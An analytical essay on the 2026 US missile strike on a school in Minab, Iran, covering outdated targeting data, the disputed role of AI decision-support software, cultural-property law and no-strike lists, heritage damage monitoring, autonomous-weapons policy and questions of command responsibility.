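In July, CNN reported that the software for developing targets had included warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources said senior commanders ignored these warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. One of them said a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, which fits the account of the 2019 note. This is the most damaging allegation in the sequence, because it would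 mean people had been warned that their information might be wrong. But the sources do not say how many other targets carried the same warning.

The military had other chances to catch the mistake. Reviewers normally recheck a target in the day or two before a strike, and can request a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Commanders can also order an optional vetting of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone requested the image comparison or the vetting for the school.

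### The morning of the strike

School staff had already begun sending the children home. A Minab resident told Amnesty International that staff started calling parents at about 10:00, roughly 15 minutes before the government closed every school in the country. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first call and the attack.

Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, was in the yard with her preschoolers at about 11:16 when a missile hit the school steps. She said another hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that the principal had moved pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the next missile hit there. The provincial governor instead put the attack at 10:45, and Iran's education ministry counted three missiles, not two.

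The evidence for an American missile is strong. According to Just Security, the investigative group Bellingcat geolocated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base that day. Munitions experts who examined images of fragments found them consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate these missiles. The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a missile that missed the base.

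In CNA's terms, this was misidentification, and a more accurate weapon would not have helped. A collateral damage estimate probably would not have helped much either, because the file listed the school itself as the military target.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

By early December 2026, neither the investigation nor any formal acceptance of responsibility had been made public. Airwars records a statement that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, which seems to be the closest thing to an admission.

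Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the strike. Two days later President Trump blamed Iran. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) said investigators would interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. According to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, the general submitted a first version of the investigation in April and Central Command has held it since.

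Admiral Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government reported, and that it was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. His description is hard to reconcile with the fence in the satellite images, unless he meant the whole block. More than two dozen senators demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was "ongoing", according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), which also quotes Trump as saying "I don't think it was us" in June.

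The military also held back part of its usual review of a strike. Within a week, staff had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which cover basics such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. At Minab, both would have been true. In the next stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, use all the available intelligence to judge what happened. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, according to CNN's sources, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

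The sources disagree about the reason. One said the review could not run alongside an independent investigation, which is plausible. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Central Command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. The people most likely to use any other outdated record in the database had therefore not been told how the first mistake happened.

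In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. In October, Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the Pentagon's own report until after the elections of 3 November, though it had been nearly finished for months. The report had not appeared by the elections. Two weeks later, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still assessing the legality of the strike from the "available evidence".

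### The dispute over AI's part

Many people immediately suspected AI, partly because American forces were using Maven in the campaign. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, the language model in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This figure warrants some caution because it is suspiciously close to the number of targets struck that day, most of which planners had presumably chosen long before the war.

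*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the opposite account, based on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base was a fixed target, probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Maven's AI is designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets, so nobody needed it to find this one. In the sources' view, people missed changes in the satellite images and failed to find, or to record, public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed it.

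Good evidence supports this account. Investigators had considered whether AI or other data-processing software was to blame, and officials told The New York Times in March that this was unlikely. The mistake also resembles one made long before Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin".

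But Albergotti wrote in March, and later reporting makes his conclusion look too firm. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from Crust News, relays an October Bloomberg article saying that the unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and an overreliance on AI. This account is second-hand, the report may still change, and "overreliance" is not explained. Software may have recommended the school as a target, though that fits poorly with the school already being on file as one. Or staff may have treated an old entry as current because it appeared in a modern system, which would be closer to automation bias than to a bad recommendation.

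New software can also be used to plan a strike on a target that is decades old. Maven helped match units to targets and plan attacks in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Nobody has shown that it did either for the school. If it did, it would have worked out how to hit the building efficiently while accepting the database's description of the building.

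Knowing how much time reviewers had for each target, and whether Maven had reduced it, would do most to settle the dispute. The Pentagon could answer this by publishing when somebody last looked at a current image of the school, how many other targets that person had to review, and what happened when the warning appeared. Without those records, it is reasonable to conclude that bad data was a cause and that AI's contribution is unknown.

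### Better connections or more time to look

The strike on Minab shows that somebody in a large organisation can know a building is a school without the person who approves the strike finding out, even when communications are working. Like the rest of the campaign, the strike was not the work of a mosaic force, and nothing suggests that jamming had cut anyone off.

One response is to connect the systems better. If the analyst's tool had fed into MIDB, the entry might have changed in 2019, seven years before the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times they hope for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd. Such checks would probably have worked at Minab, where the evidence was plentiful and public.

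The connection would have to do more than deliver the note. STITCHES-style translation could put a comment reading "now a school" into a field that the planning software ignores, leaving the target's official category as "military". Somebody needs the authority to change the category, but an analyst can be wrong, or an enemy can paint a playground beside a missile store. A sensible rule might be to suspend a target with such a note until a person has looked at it, but keep the entry.

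CNN's reporting is the main reason to doubt that a better-connected system would have been enough to get the school off the target list. If its sources are right, the software warned people that intelligence was old, and they carried on. A general warning about age is easier to dismiss than a specific note about a school, especially if the warning appears on hundreds of entries. But commanders determined to keep to the schedule could also have ignored a specific note from a better-connected system.

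The other reading is that faster systems leave people less time to check targets. This is a serious concern in a long campaign, but the first day of a war that the United States chose to start is not the best example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty analysts have to check 1,000 fixed targets. At ten minutes per target, each analyst needs just over eight hours. At four hours per target, each needs 25 eight-hour days. Planners who had worked on the list for months could have fitted in either, unless they settled the final selection very late.

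Time may therefore have been short partly because too few people were assigned to the task or interested in it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to do it. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Software that produces targets faster makes the shortage worse if the number of people checking them stays the same. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff the year before.

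More reviewers help only if they look at different evidence. Suppose five people check a target and each misses an outdated entry one time in ten. If each uses a fresh source, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). If all five read the same database entry, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the error may get through almost as often as it would with one reviewer. The school seems to have passed several reviews that relied on the same outdated entry.

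A mosaic force could catch this kind of error or repeat it on a larger scale. It would have many cheap sensors, and a single drone sent ahead of the missile might have shown children in a painted yard. But the control software in the CSBA design would plan an attack on any building listed as naval in the target file. Every cell in the network would have access to the same wrong entry, and any of them might have a weapon within range.

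A re-verification rule would be most useful if the software enforced it. For example, the software could block a fixed target from any plan until somebody had compared a recent image with the file, and record the name of any commander who overrode the block. The delay would matter little for a building that had stood in the same place for more than a decade, but commanders would need an exception for urgent targets, such as a mobile launcher about to fire.

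## How cultural property is recorded, recognised and missed

Cultural property is often harder to recognise from the air than the Minab school, whose sports field and painted walls would have been visible in a recent photograph. A 400-year-old house may have the same flat roof as the garage beside it, and a buried city may look like a low hill. Such places are safer if somebody has already identified them and entered them in a record that planners use.

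### What the law protects

The main treaty on cultural property in war is the 1954 Hague Convention. It covers property of great importance to a people's heritage, including monuments, archaeological sites, groups of historic buildings, works of art, and the museums and libraries that hold collections. Countries that have joined must not attack this property. They must also keep their own forces from using it, or its immediate surroundings, in ways likely to expose it to damage. Both duties can be waived where military necessity "imperatively requires" it, but the Convention does not define that phrase.

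| Treaty | Protection from attack | Does it bind the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 Hague Convention | No attacks unless military necessity imperatively requires one | Yes, since 2009 |
| Additional Protocol I (1977), Article 53 | No hostile acts against monuments, works of art or places of worship that form part of peoples' cultural or spiritual heritage | No, it signed but never ratified |
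| Second Protocol to the Hague Convention (1999) | No attacks unless the property's function has made it a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage | No |

Article 53 has no exception for necessity, though most lawyers accept that a monument can lose its protection if troops turn it into a military objective. Customary law also protects cultural property, but governments disagree about the details.

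When the United States ratified the Hague Convention, it added an understanding that commanders should be judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This standard is fair to an officer who had no way of knowing what a building was, but it could also excuse a commander for a strike that a better database would have prevented.

The Second Protocol adds a rule about rank that is hard to apply in mosaic warfare. Only the commander of a battalion or larger force may decide to invoke military necessity, unless circumstances do not permit this. A lieutenant with twenty drones would not normally qualify, but jamming might count as such a circumstance. The rule does not bind American officers, but their drones might share a network with those of several allies it does bind, including Britain, Canada and Germany.

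The Second Protocol also created "enhanced protection" for sites of the greatest importance to humanity. Krista Pikkat, who directs UNESCO's work on culture in emergencies, says in UNOG Newsroom's *World Heritage protection during the war in the Middle East* that Lebanon requested this status for 34 sites in 2024. Another 39 Lebanese sites were provisionally added to UNESCO's list on 1 April 2026. Iran also asked for more listings, according to Newsday. But neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Second Protocol, so a listing creates no treaty duty for them, though it may make an attack more embarrassing.

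### From an inventory to a no-strike list

Each US regional command keeps a no-strike list for its area. Intelligence analysts, embassies, other government departments and outside experts can propose entries. Staff check what and where each place is, then record its name, category and coordinates. Planning software can use these entries easily, because it only has to reject any plan that targets a listed place.

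In 2026, UNESCO supplied material for such lists by giving all parties the coordinates of World Heritage sites and other sites of national significance, according to ArtDependence's *UNESCO expresses Concern over the Protection of Cultural Heritage Sites* (2026). PBS's *U.S. and Israeli strikes are damaging Iranian historical sites* reports that UNESCO did this in advance. The coordinates were therefore available, but that does not prove that anyone loaded them into a targeting system.

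A complete list would be long. Iran's own heritage register has more than 34,000 sites, and some experts think it leaves many out (Geranpayeh, 2026, *Iran’s heritage experts race to repair damaged sites as negotiations stall*). Twenty analysts spending ten minutes on each site would need about 35 working days. That is feasible before a war planned months ahead, but not after the fighting has started.

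An unlisted site keeps its legal protection, but in practice it would have to rely on somebody recognising it. A computer-vision program might correctly label a medieval caravanserai "building" and an excavation "earthworks", but neither label would give the lieutenant a reason to stop.

A site's status can also change when troops move in. If soldiers store missiles in a listed mosque in the port town, a commander may be allowed to attack it, but must first establish that the missiles are there and consider other ways of dealing with them. If the soldiers leave, the commander no longer has that reason to attack. Somebody has to restore the no-strike entry as promptly as they suspended it, or the mosque will stay on a target list for the same reason the Minab school did.

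Such a claim can be hard to check, as with the Great Omari Mosque in Gaza City. The Israeli military said it had struck a Hamas tunnel there but published no evidence, Daily Sabah reports. An independent UN commission said it knew of no evidence for a tunnel shaft at the mosque, and that even a legitimate target there would not have justified so much damage.

In Iran, some of the responsibility for the damage may lie with the government. A senior official at the heritage ministry said the ministry owned only 38 of the 149 monuments damaged in the war. Bodies including the armed forces held the other 111, according to Radio Farda's *میراث فرهنگی از نامه به خامنه‌ای برای انتقال برخی تأسیسات*. These figures do not show how many of the monuments had a military use, since bodies other than the armed forces held some of the 111. The ministry had asked Iran's leadership to move some installations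 out of the protected zones around historic sites.

Careful planning can sometimes spare a monument next to a military target. In 2011, Libyan government forces parked radar vehicles beside a Roman building at Ras Almargeb, near the ancient city of Leptis Magna. Archaeologists had sent lists of Libyan sites to military planners, and NATO aircraft destroyed the vehicles with only slight damage to the building. To spare the building, the planners had to know it was there and have a small enough weapon.

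### Why a point on a map is not enough

Golestan Palace in Tehran was well recorded as cultural property. It is a World Heritage site, and UNESCO had shared its coordinates. Early in March 2026, an airstrike hit Arag Square, inside the buffer zone around the palace, and the debris and shock wave reportedly damaged the palace. Iran International reported that the blast shattered windows and mirrorwork in several halls. Nobody seems to have aimed at the palace, so an order not to hit it would not have prevented the damage.

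A useful record would therefore include the site's outline and how close an explosion can safely be. That distance depends on the weapon. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive. Suppose 10 kilograms of explosive can break old glass 100 metres away. A weapon with 270 kilograms, 27 times as much, could do so at 100 × ∛27 = 300 metres. A fixed 200-metre ring would be wider than necessary for the first weapon and too narrow for the second. The record should also mention the mirrorwork, because an estimate of expected harm that includes only deaths and collapsed buildings could be zero.

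Single points work even less well for large places. If the port town's old quarter measures 1,000 by 600 metres, it covers 60 hectares. A circle with a radius of 100 metres around a point in the middle covers about 3 hectares, so a plan could avoid the circle and still hit anywhere in the other 95 percent of the quarter. The Trans-Iranian Railway, another World Heritage site that the war damaged, is almost 1,400 kilometres long, so no single point can describe it. An army may also have military reasons to attack a railway.

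Cemeteries and archaeological landscapes may also have invisible edges. Graves can continue beyond a wall, and the most important part of an ancient settlement may be under a field. A planner deciding where to strike a missile launcher might choose that field because it is empty and a strike there would keep people safe. This would often be the right choice, but the planner should know that the strike could damage what is buried there.

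Even a precise-looking coordinate may mark the wrong building. EAMENA, an archaeological project that records endangered sites in the Middle East and North Africa, examined satellite images of 524 sites up to December 2025 for its *Remote-sensing Assessment of Heritage Sites in the Gaza Strip*. Some of its coordinates for Gaza's crowded old city were uncertain, so its analysts may have assessed the wrong building. If houses are 10 metres wide, an error of 30 metres moves the point three houses away. Archaeologists can correct that in the next edition, but a military planner who makes the same mistake may destroy the building the entry was meant to protect.

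Drawing wider boundaries would prevent some of these errors, but it would also give an enemy more places to put a radar that American forces were reluctant to attack. A 100-metre margin around the old quarter would raise the protected area from 60 hectares to about 95. Requiring a review and a smaller weapon for strikes inside the margin seems more workable than forbidding them all.

### Recognising the Blue Shield from the air

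The Hague Convention created a blue and white shield to mark cultural property, and UNESCO has helped Lebanon put it on protected sites. But marking is usually optional, and an unmarked monument keeps its protection, so software should not treat a missing shield as permission to attack.

The emblem's size partly determines whether a camera can pick it out. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a two-metre shield is fewer than seven pixels across, and a ten-metre shield is about 33. A low-flying drone would get a much sharper picture, but at night a crew may depend on infrared, in which a painted emblem may not stand out. The Australian field experiments with protective symbols are encouraging, but a program that can find a red cross would still need training and tests on blue shields.

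Several of the damaged buildings in Iran carried the blue shield emblem, Iran International reports. The governor of Isfahan said that serious damage occurred there even after people had put blue shields on the roofs of important buildings, according to Briefly's *The Cultural Heritage Sites Damaged by the U.S.-Israel War on Iran*. He was an official of a country at war, and his statement doesn't show whether anyone planning the strikes saw the shields. An emblem also can't protect a building from a blast in the next street. If an attacker wants to destroy a people's heritage, the emblem may help them find it.

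### Documented damage in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

UNESCO counts only damage that it has verified, so its totals are cautious. The table sets them beside larger counts by other bodies.

| Place | Sites UNESCO had verified as damaged | How UNESCO checked | A larger count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 560 by 23 September 2026 | Comparison of several sources, with satellite images | 2,234, published by the government's newspaper in December 2026 |
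| Gaza | 164 by 24 March 2026 | Satellite images and a ground survey during the October 2025 ceasefire | 226, from the human rights group Al Mezan |
| Iran | 4 by 17 April 2026 | Satellite images from before and after, or inspections | 149, from the heritage ministry |

The Ukrainian total includes 283 buildings of historic or artistic interest and 164 religious buildings, but only eight archaeological sites, according to Népszava's *UNESCO* (2026). Archaeological sites may have suffered less, but damage to a buried settlement is also harder to notice and report than a church fire. ICOMOS (2026), an international body of conservation specialists, described one of the year's most serious cases, a 15 June attack that reportedly set fire to the roof of the Dormition Cathedral, part of the World Heritage-listed Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery. The much higher government figure comes from Урядовий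 кур’єр's *Втрати нашої культури внаслідок російської агресії* (2026).

The number of damaged cultural sites reported in Gaza depends on the inventory used, because the destruction of an unlisted place is not counted. La Arena's *Importantes daños en Gaza* (2026) reports that UNESCO put the damaged share at 76 percent, which implies that UNESCO assessed about 216 sites. Al Mezan started from about 316 and found damage at 226, or 72 percent. Its researchers used field visits, interviews and documents, and they included cemeteries and traditional markets, according to PNGO Portal's *Cultural Genocide*. The percentages are similar, but Al Mezan's longer list contains 62 more damaged places than UNESCO's.

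UNESCO's figure for Iran mostly reflects how little it had been able to confirm by mid-April. The four sites were Golestan Palace, the Sa'dabad and old Senate palaces, and a synagogue in Tehran. A month earlier, UN Geneva's *War in the Middle East* (2026) had also listed Chehel Sotoun Palace and the Masjed-e Jame mosque in Isfahan as damaged, along with buildings near the prehistoric sites of the Khorramabad Valley. Iran's ministry has better access, but it also has an interest in publicising the damage.

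Geranpayeh calls the scale of the damage unprecedented in recent American military history. She cites a Reuters investigation that found no damage to UNESCO-listed sites in two decades of campaigns by the United States and its allies in Iraq, Syria, Libya and Afghanistan. The comparison leaves out sites that were unlisted at the time, such as Babylon. American and Polish troops damaged its ruins by running a military base there after 2003, and UNESCO did not list it until 2019.

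These counts do not link the damage to AI or networked targeting. They record what happened to a site, but seldom who chose the target or with what software. Maven was used in the Iran campaign, but this does not show that it contributed to the damage, particularly as Israel was bombing the same country. Heritage losses in the three wars are therefore good evidence that existing protections fail, but not evidence for Devitt's claim that networks make the failure worse.

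### Losses that coordinates cannot record

Suppose fishing families hold a ceremony every spring at a small shrine in the port town. The shrine is on the no-strike list, and no weapon hits it. But the strikes destroy the harbour, the families move to three cities, and the ceremony stops. A damage survey would record the shrine as intact but would not record the loss of the ceremony.

Pikkat described a threat to the "living heritage of the communities" in the Middle East. The International Law Association's *Iran's cultural heritage* explains that displacement can separate people from their objects or make their traditions very hard to practise. Specialists at Golestan Palace can collect and label the broken pieces of a ceiling and perhaps put them back, but they have no comparable procedure for a song whose last singers have scattered. People do sometimes revive their traditions in exile.

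Technology is least able to address this part of Devitt's warning about "culture". A planner could mark the harbour as important to the community, or ask someone who knows the town what people do there. That would help with a few well-known places, but it would not predict which families will leave. The loss may also come from months of fighting rather than from any one strike that a commander could have refused.

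### Monitoring heritage by satellite

Satellites have become the main way to follow damage in places that inspectors cannot reach. UNESCO and the United Nations Satellite Centre completed more than 800 image analyses in three years, covering over 4,000 heritage sites in more than 20 countries, according to UNITAR, the UN institute that runs the centre. Satellite images can reveal structural damage, looting and earth-moving, but not broken mirrors under an undamaged roof. Someone therefore still had to walk through the Golestan halls to check them.

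EAMENA has used the same approach in Gaza. In early 2025 it estimated that at least half of the listed sites had been damaged. Michael Fradley, an Oxford archaeologist, said in the Museums Association's *Will there be a place for culture in the reconstruction of Gaza* (2026) that the true figure might by then be significantly higher, but that checking on the ground was still difficult. EAMENA plans to monitor a smaller group of important sites by satellite and to carry out detailed inspections where possible.

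Machine learning could search more images than these teams have time to examine. One public dataset for training such software contains monthly satellite images of 675 archaeological sites in Afghanistan over eight years, during which looters dug into 135 of the sites. A program that labelled every site "not looted" would be right 80 percent of the time but find no looting, so accuracy alone is a poor test. In tests on this dataset, programs did better with a whole series of images than with a single one, probably because it is hard to tell that a pit is new without an earlier picture of the same ground.

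These tools mostly document harm after it has happened. The same records could be more useful before a strike if heritage specialists supplied site outlines instead of map points, along with recent images and notes on what a nearby blast would break. A military would have to assign someone to import the records and answer questions, and keep that person in post when the war began.

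## Who is responsible when a decision is spread out

If nobody has that job and a strike destroys a site missing from the list, it is hard to say who is at fault. The law of war requires somebody to make certain checks before and during every attack. A mosaic force would divide those checks among analysts, engineers, commanders and machines, and some of the people might never speak to one another.

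### The checks the law requires

Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I set out most of these duties. An attacker must distinguish civilians from military targets, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. The attacker must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

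The United States never ratified the treaty, but customary law, which binds every country, imposes similar duties. Brian Hudson summarises the customary rules on verifying targets and cancelling attacks in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a lieutenant with two minutes is required to do less checking than a staff with two months.

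Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A lieutenant who approves a plan clearly decides upon the attack, but if software generated the plan, who planned it is less clear. A program cannot owe legal duties, and the engineers who designed its scoring may never have heard of the port town.

The table follows one strike on the radar above the town. An analyst has labelled the radar in a satellite image, the control software has drawn up three plans, and the lieutenant has approved one. Jamming has cut the lieutenant off from the colonel.

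| Duty | Who could perform it | What they know | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | The analyst, then the lieutenant | The analyst has seen the image | The lieutenant may see only the label, without the image's date |
| Choose less harmful means | The lieutenant | How the three plans differ | Any less harmful plan that the software left out |
| Judge proportionality | The lieutenant | The casualty estimate | How much the radar matters to the wider operation, which the colonel knows |
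| Cancel if the facts change | Anyone who can see the road and reach the drones | An operator in another cell sees the ferry passengers | That operator does not know a strike is coming |

In the last row, the force as a whole has the information it needs to stop the strike. But the operator who sees forty people on the road has no reason to call, and the lieutenant still thinks the road is empty. Neither has obviously done anything wrong. Customary law places the duty to cancel on each party to the conflict. To excuse the attack, the United States would therefore have to show that it had done what was feasible to get the warning from one cell to the other, not merely that each person knew only half the facts.

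A lawful strike can still be unwise if, for example, it angers an ally or loses the cooperation of local people. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), British targeting practice has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser consider whether they should. The isolated lieutenant would have neither adviser, and it is hard to see how the software could replace the policy adviser, because no fixed rule determines whether a lawful strike is wise.

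### Proportionality when one plan contains many strikes

Suppose the hill has three radars instead of one, and aircraft can use the route past the town only if all three stop working. Planners expect each strike to kill or injure two civilians. The first strike achieves almost nothing by itself, so any civilian harm from it looks excessive if it is judged alone. But a commander might reasonably accept six civilian casualties from three strikes that together open the route.

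Several countries, including Britain, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The statute of the International Criminal Court also refers to the "overall" advantage. Judging the whole attack makes sense for the three radars, but it can also hide a bad strike inside a good plan. If the software adds a fourth strike, on a supply truck beside a block of flats, with five expected casualties, the total rises from six to eleven. A commander who looks only at the total might still accept eleven casualties to open an air route, even though destroying the truck does nothing to open it. A careful commander would ask what the whole plan achieves and whether each strike contributes to it, which is much harder with sixty strikes than with four.

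Article 51 forbids bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were a single objective, even when one order covers them all.

The balance can also change during the operation. If each radar strike has an 80 percent chance of success, all three will succeed about 51 percent of the time (0.8³). There is a 36 percent chance (1 − 0.8²) that at least one of the first two will fail. The third strike would then harm two people without opening the route, unless another drone could destroy the remaining radar. The commander should consider cancelling the third strike, but a drone that has lost contact would not receive word of the failure. An advance directive could require the third drone to attack only after it receives confirmation that the first two strikes worked. This would protect civilians, but jamming could block the confirmation and prevent the third strike even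 when the first two had succeeded.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States prefers "judgment" to "control" because "control" might imply that a weapon needs constant human input.

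The directive does not define the appropriate level. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The vagueness is reasonable for a policy that has to cover both missile defences and drones that search for trucks, but it gives an investigator little guidance on whether a lieutenant's ten-second approval was good enough.

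The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. They check the testing plans, the legal review and whether the design "accounts for risks to non-targets". The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need this review, and neither do some supervised defensive systems.

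Much therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target. A lieutenant who approves a strike on one identified radar has probably selected it, but one who approves a plan to destroy "any launcher near the harbour" has not, because under the directive a general class of targets is not a specific group. The directive is fairly plain about this boundary, although Just Security suggests that the Pentagon leaves it unclear.

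The 2023 directive is less clear about target groups that break up. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation it detected twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack. The directive keeps the older rule that a weapon must stop or seek operator input if it cannot complete an attack as intended, which should help if the weapon can detect the problem.

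The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to exclude most decision-support software, including Maven and probably most of a mosaic force's control software. This is arguable, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system, and the directive mentions software that points out targets as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Still, officials could review every armed drone in a mosaic force without reviewing the program that selects which drones a commander may choose from.

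The directive also requires a new review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions or likely targets change substantially. A mosaic force might connect a weapon to an unfamiliar sensor several times in an afternoon, and the directive does not specify whether this counts as such a change.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by early September, but it is unclear whether a new version is in force. The order places accountability for military AI in the chain of command, not with outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Also in June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would protect civilians in countries that host American forces and stop adversaries from manipulating weapons into harming them.

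A House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would address part of the gap. Hudson reports that it would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences operational planning, the choice of targets and recommendations to attack.

### The Geneva talks

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

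The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of a watered-down mandate. For now, the outcome gives commanders no new legal duties.

A binding treaty might not cover much of what mosaic warfare would change. The treaty talks concern weapons that can identify and attack targets with some autonomy, but mosaic warfare's control software leaves a person to approve the plan. A country could obey a ban on weapons that fire on their own and still let a lieutenant approve forty strikes in a minute. The negotiators have not written the text yet, so they could still include a rule on how much consideration a person must give a plan before approving it.

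### Gaps and command responsibility

Devitt argues that people deserve moral blame for a harmful decision only if they understood the situation, could do something about it and were free to decide. People who could have informed themselves but didn't can still be at fault. In the radar strike, the operator in the other cell saw the passengers but did not know about the attack. The lieutenant could have stopped the attack but did not know about the passengers. The engineers knew about neither. Each may have a decent excuse, even though the strike might injure eight people on the road.

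Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The problem arose with computers long before AI chose targets. Devitt cites Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in 1996 about "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody seems accountable for its failures.

Others reply that the commander is responsible. Devitt summarises a 2020 argument by Miller that commanders must take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent violations by their forces, whatever weapons those forces use. A commander must therefore understand a system's purpose and limits, restrict where and when it operates, and add supervision where there are many civilians. On this view, even though the lieutenant did not know about the road, a senior officer chose to use a network that could not pass on a warning and should answer for that choice.

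This reply is convincing about duty but weaker about punishment. Command responsibility in criminal law usually concerns leaders who failed to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A drone cannot commit a crime, and the people around it may have made only honest mistakes. Somebody can therefore have had a duty to prevent the harm without being guilty of a crime when it happens. The two sides sometimes misunderstand each other because they use "responsible" for both duty and guilt.

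In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions breaks the law of war but is not in itself a war crime. To prove a war crime, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody wilfully attacked civilians or launched an indiscriminate attack, although a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of this. Bo thought the failures at Minab were so apparent that the people responsible could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk.

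That conclusion was rather strong for March 2026, when it relied on press reports about a preliminary inquiry. An analyst's knowledge that the building was no longer military does not prove that a commander knew. If true, the later allegation that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence would help Bo's case, because it concerns what the commanders themselves had seen.

Bo also looks at people who act long before the strike. Planners can choose which data a targeting platform uses and have it flag old records. Bo argues that setting it up badly could itself breach the duty to take precautions. This is a useful answer to the problem of many hands, because it gives the person who configured the software a specific duty and leaves fewer errors for the lieutenant to catch.

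The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty, so it may owe the ferry passengers compensation. But paying them would not establish who should have connected the two cells, or make anyone do it before the next attack.

### Devitt's "cooked" operators

Devitt distinguishes "bad apples", who break the rules, from "cooked apples", good soldiers whom a military places in a situation where they cannot judge well, and who then take the blame or blame themselves. A lieutenant with twenty drones and two minutes to choose among three plans could easily be one of the latter. Devitt notes that demanding work is more stressful when people have little control over its pace, and mosaic warfare would speed up decisions.

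Devitt takes a related idea, the "moral crumple zone", from a 2019 work by Elish. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they only partly controlled, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

Devitt's main example is a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, then reclassified it as "other", and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The driver that night was looking at a phone. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also made the safety system less sensitive because the alerts distracted drivers.

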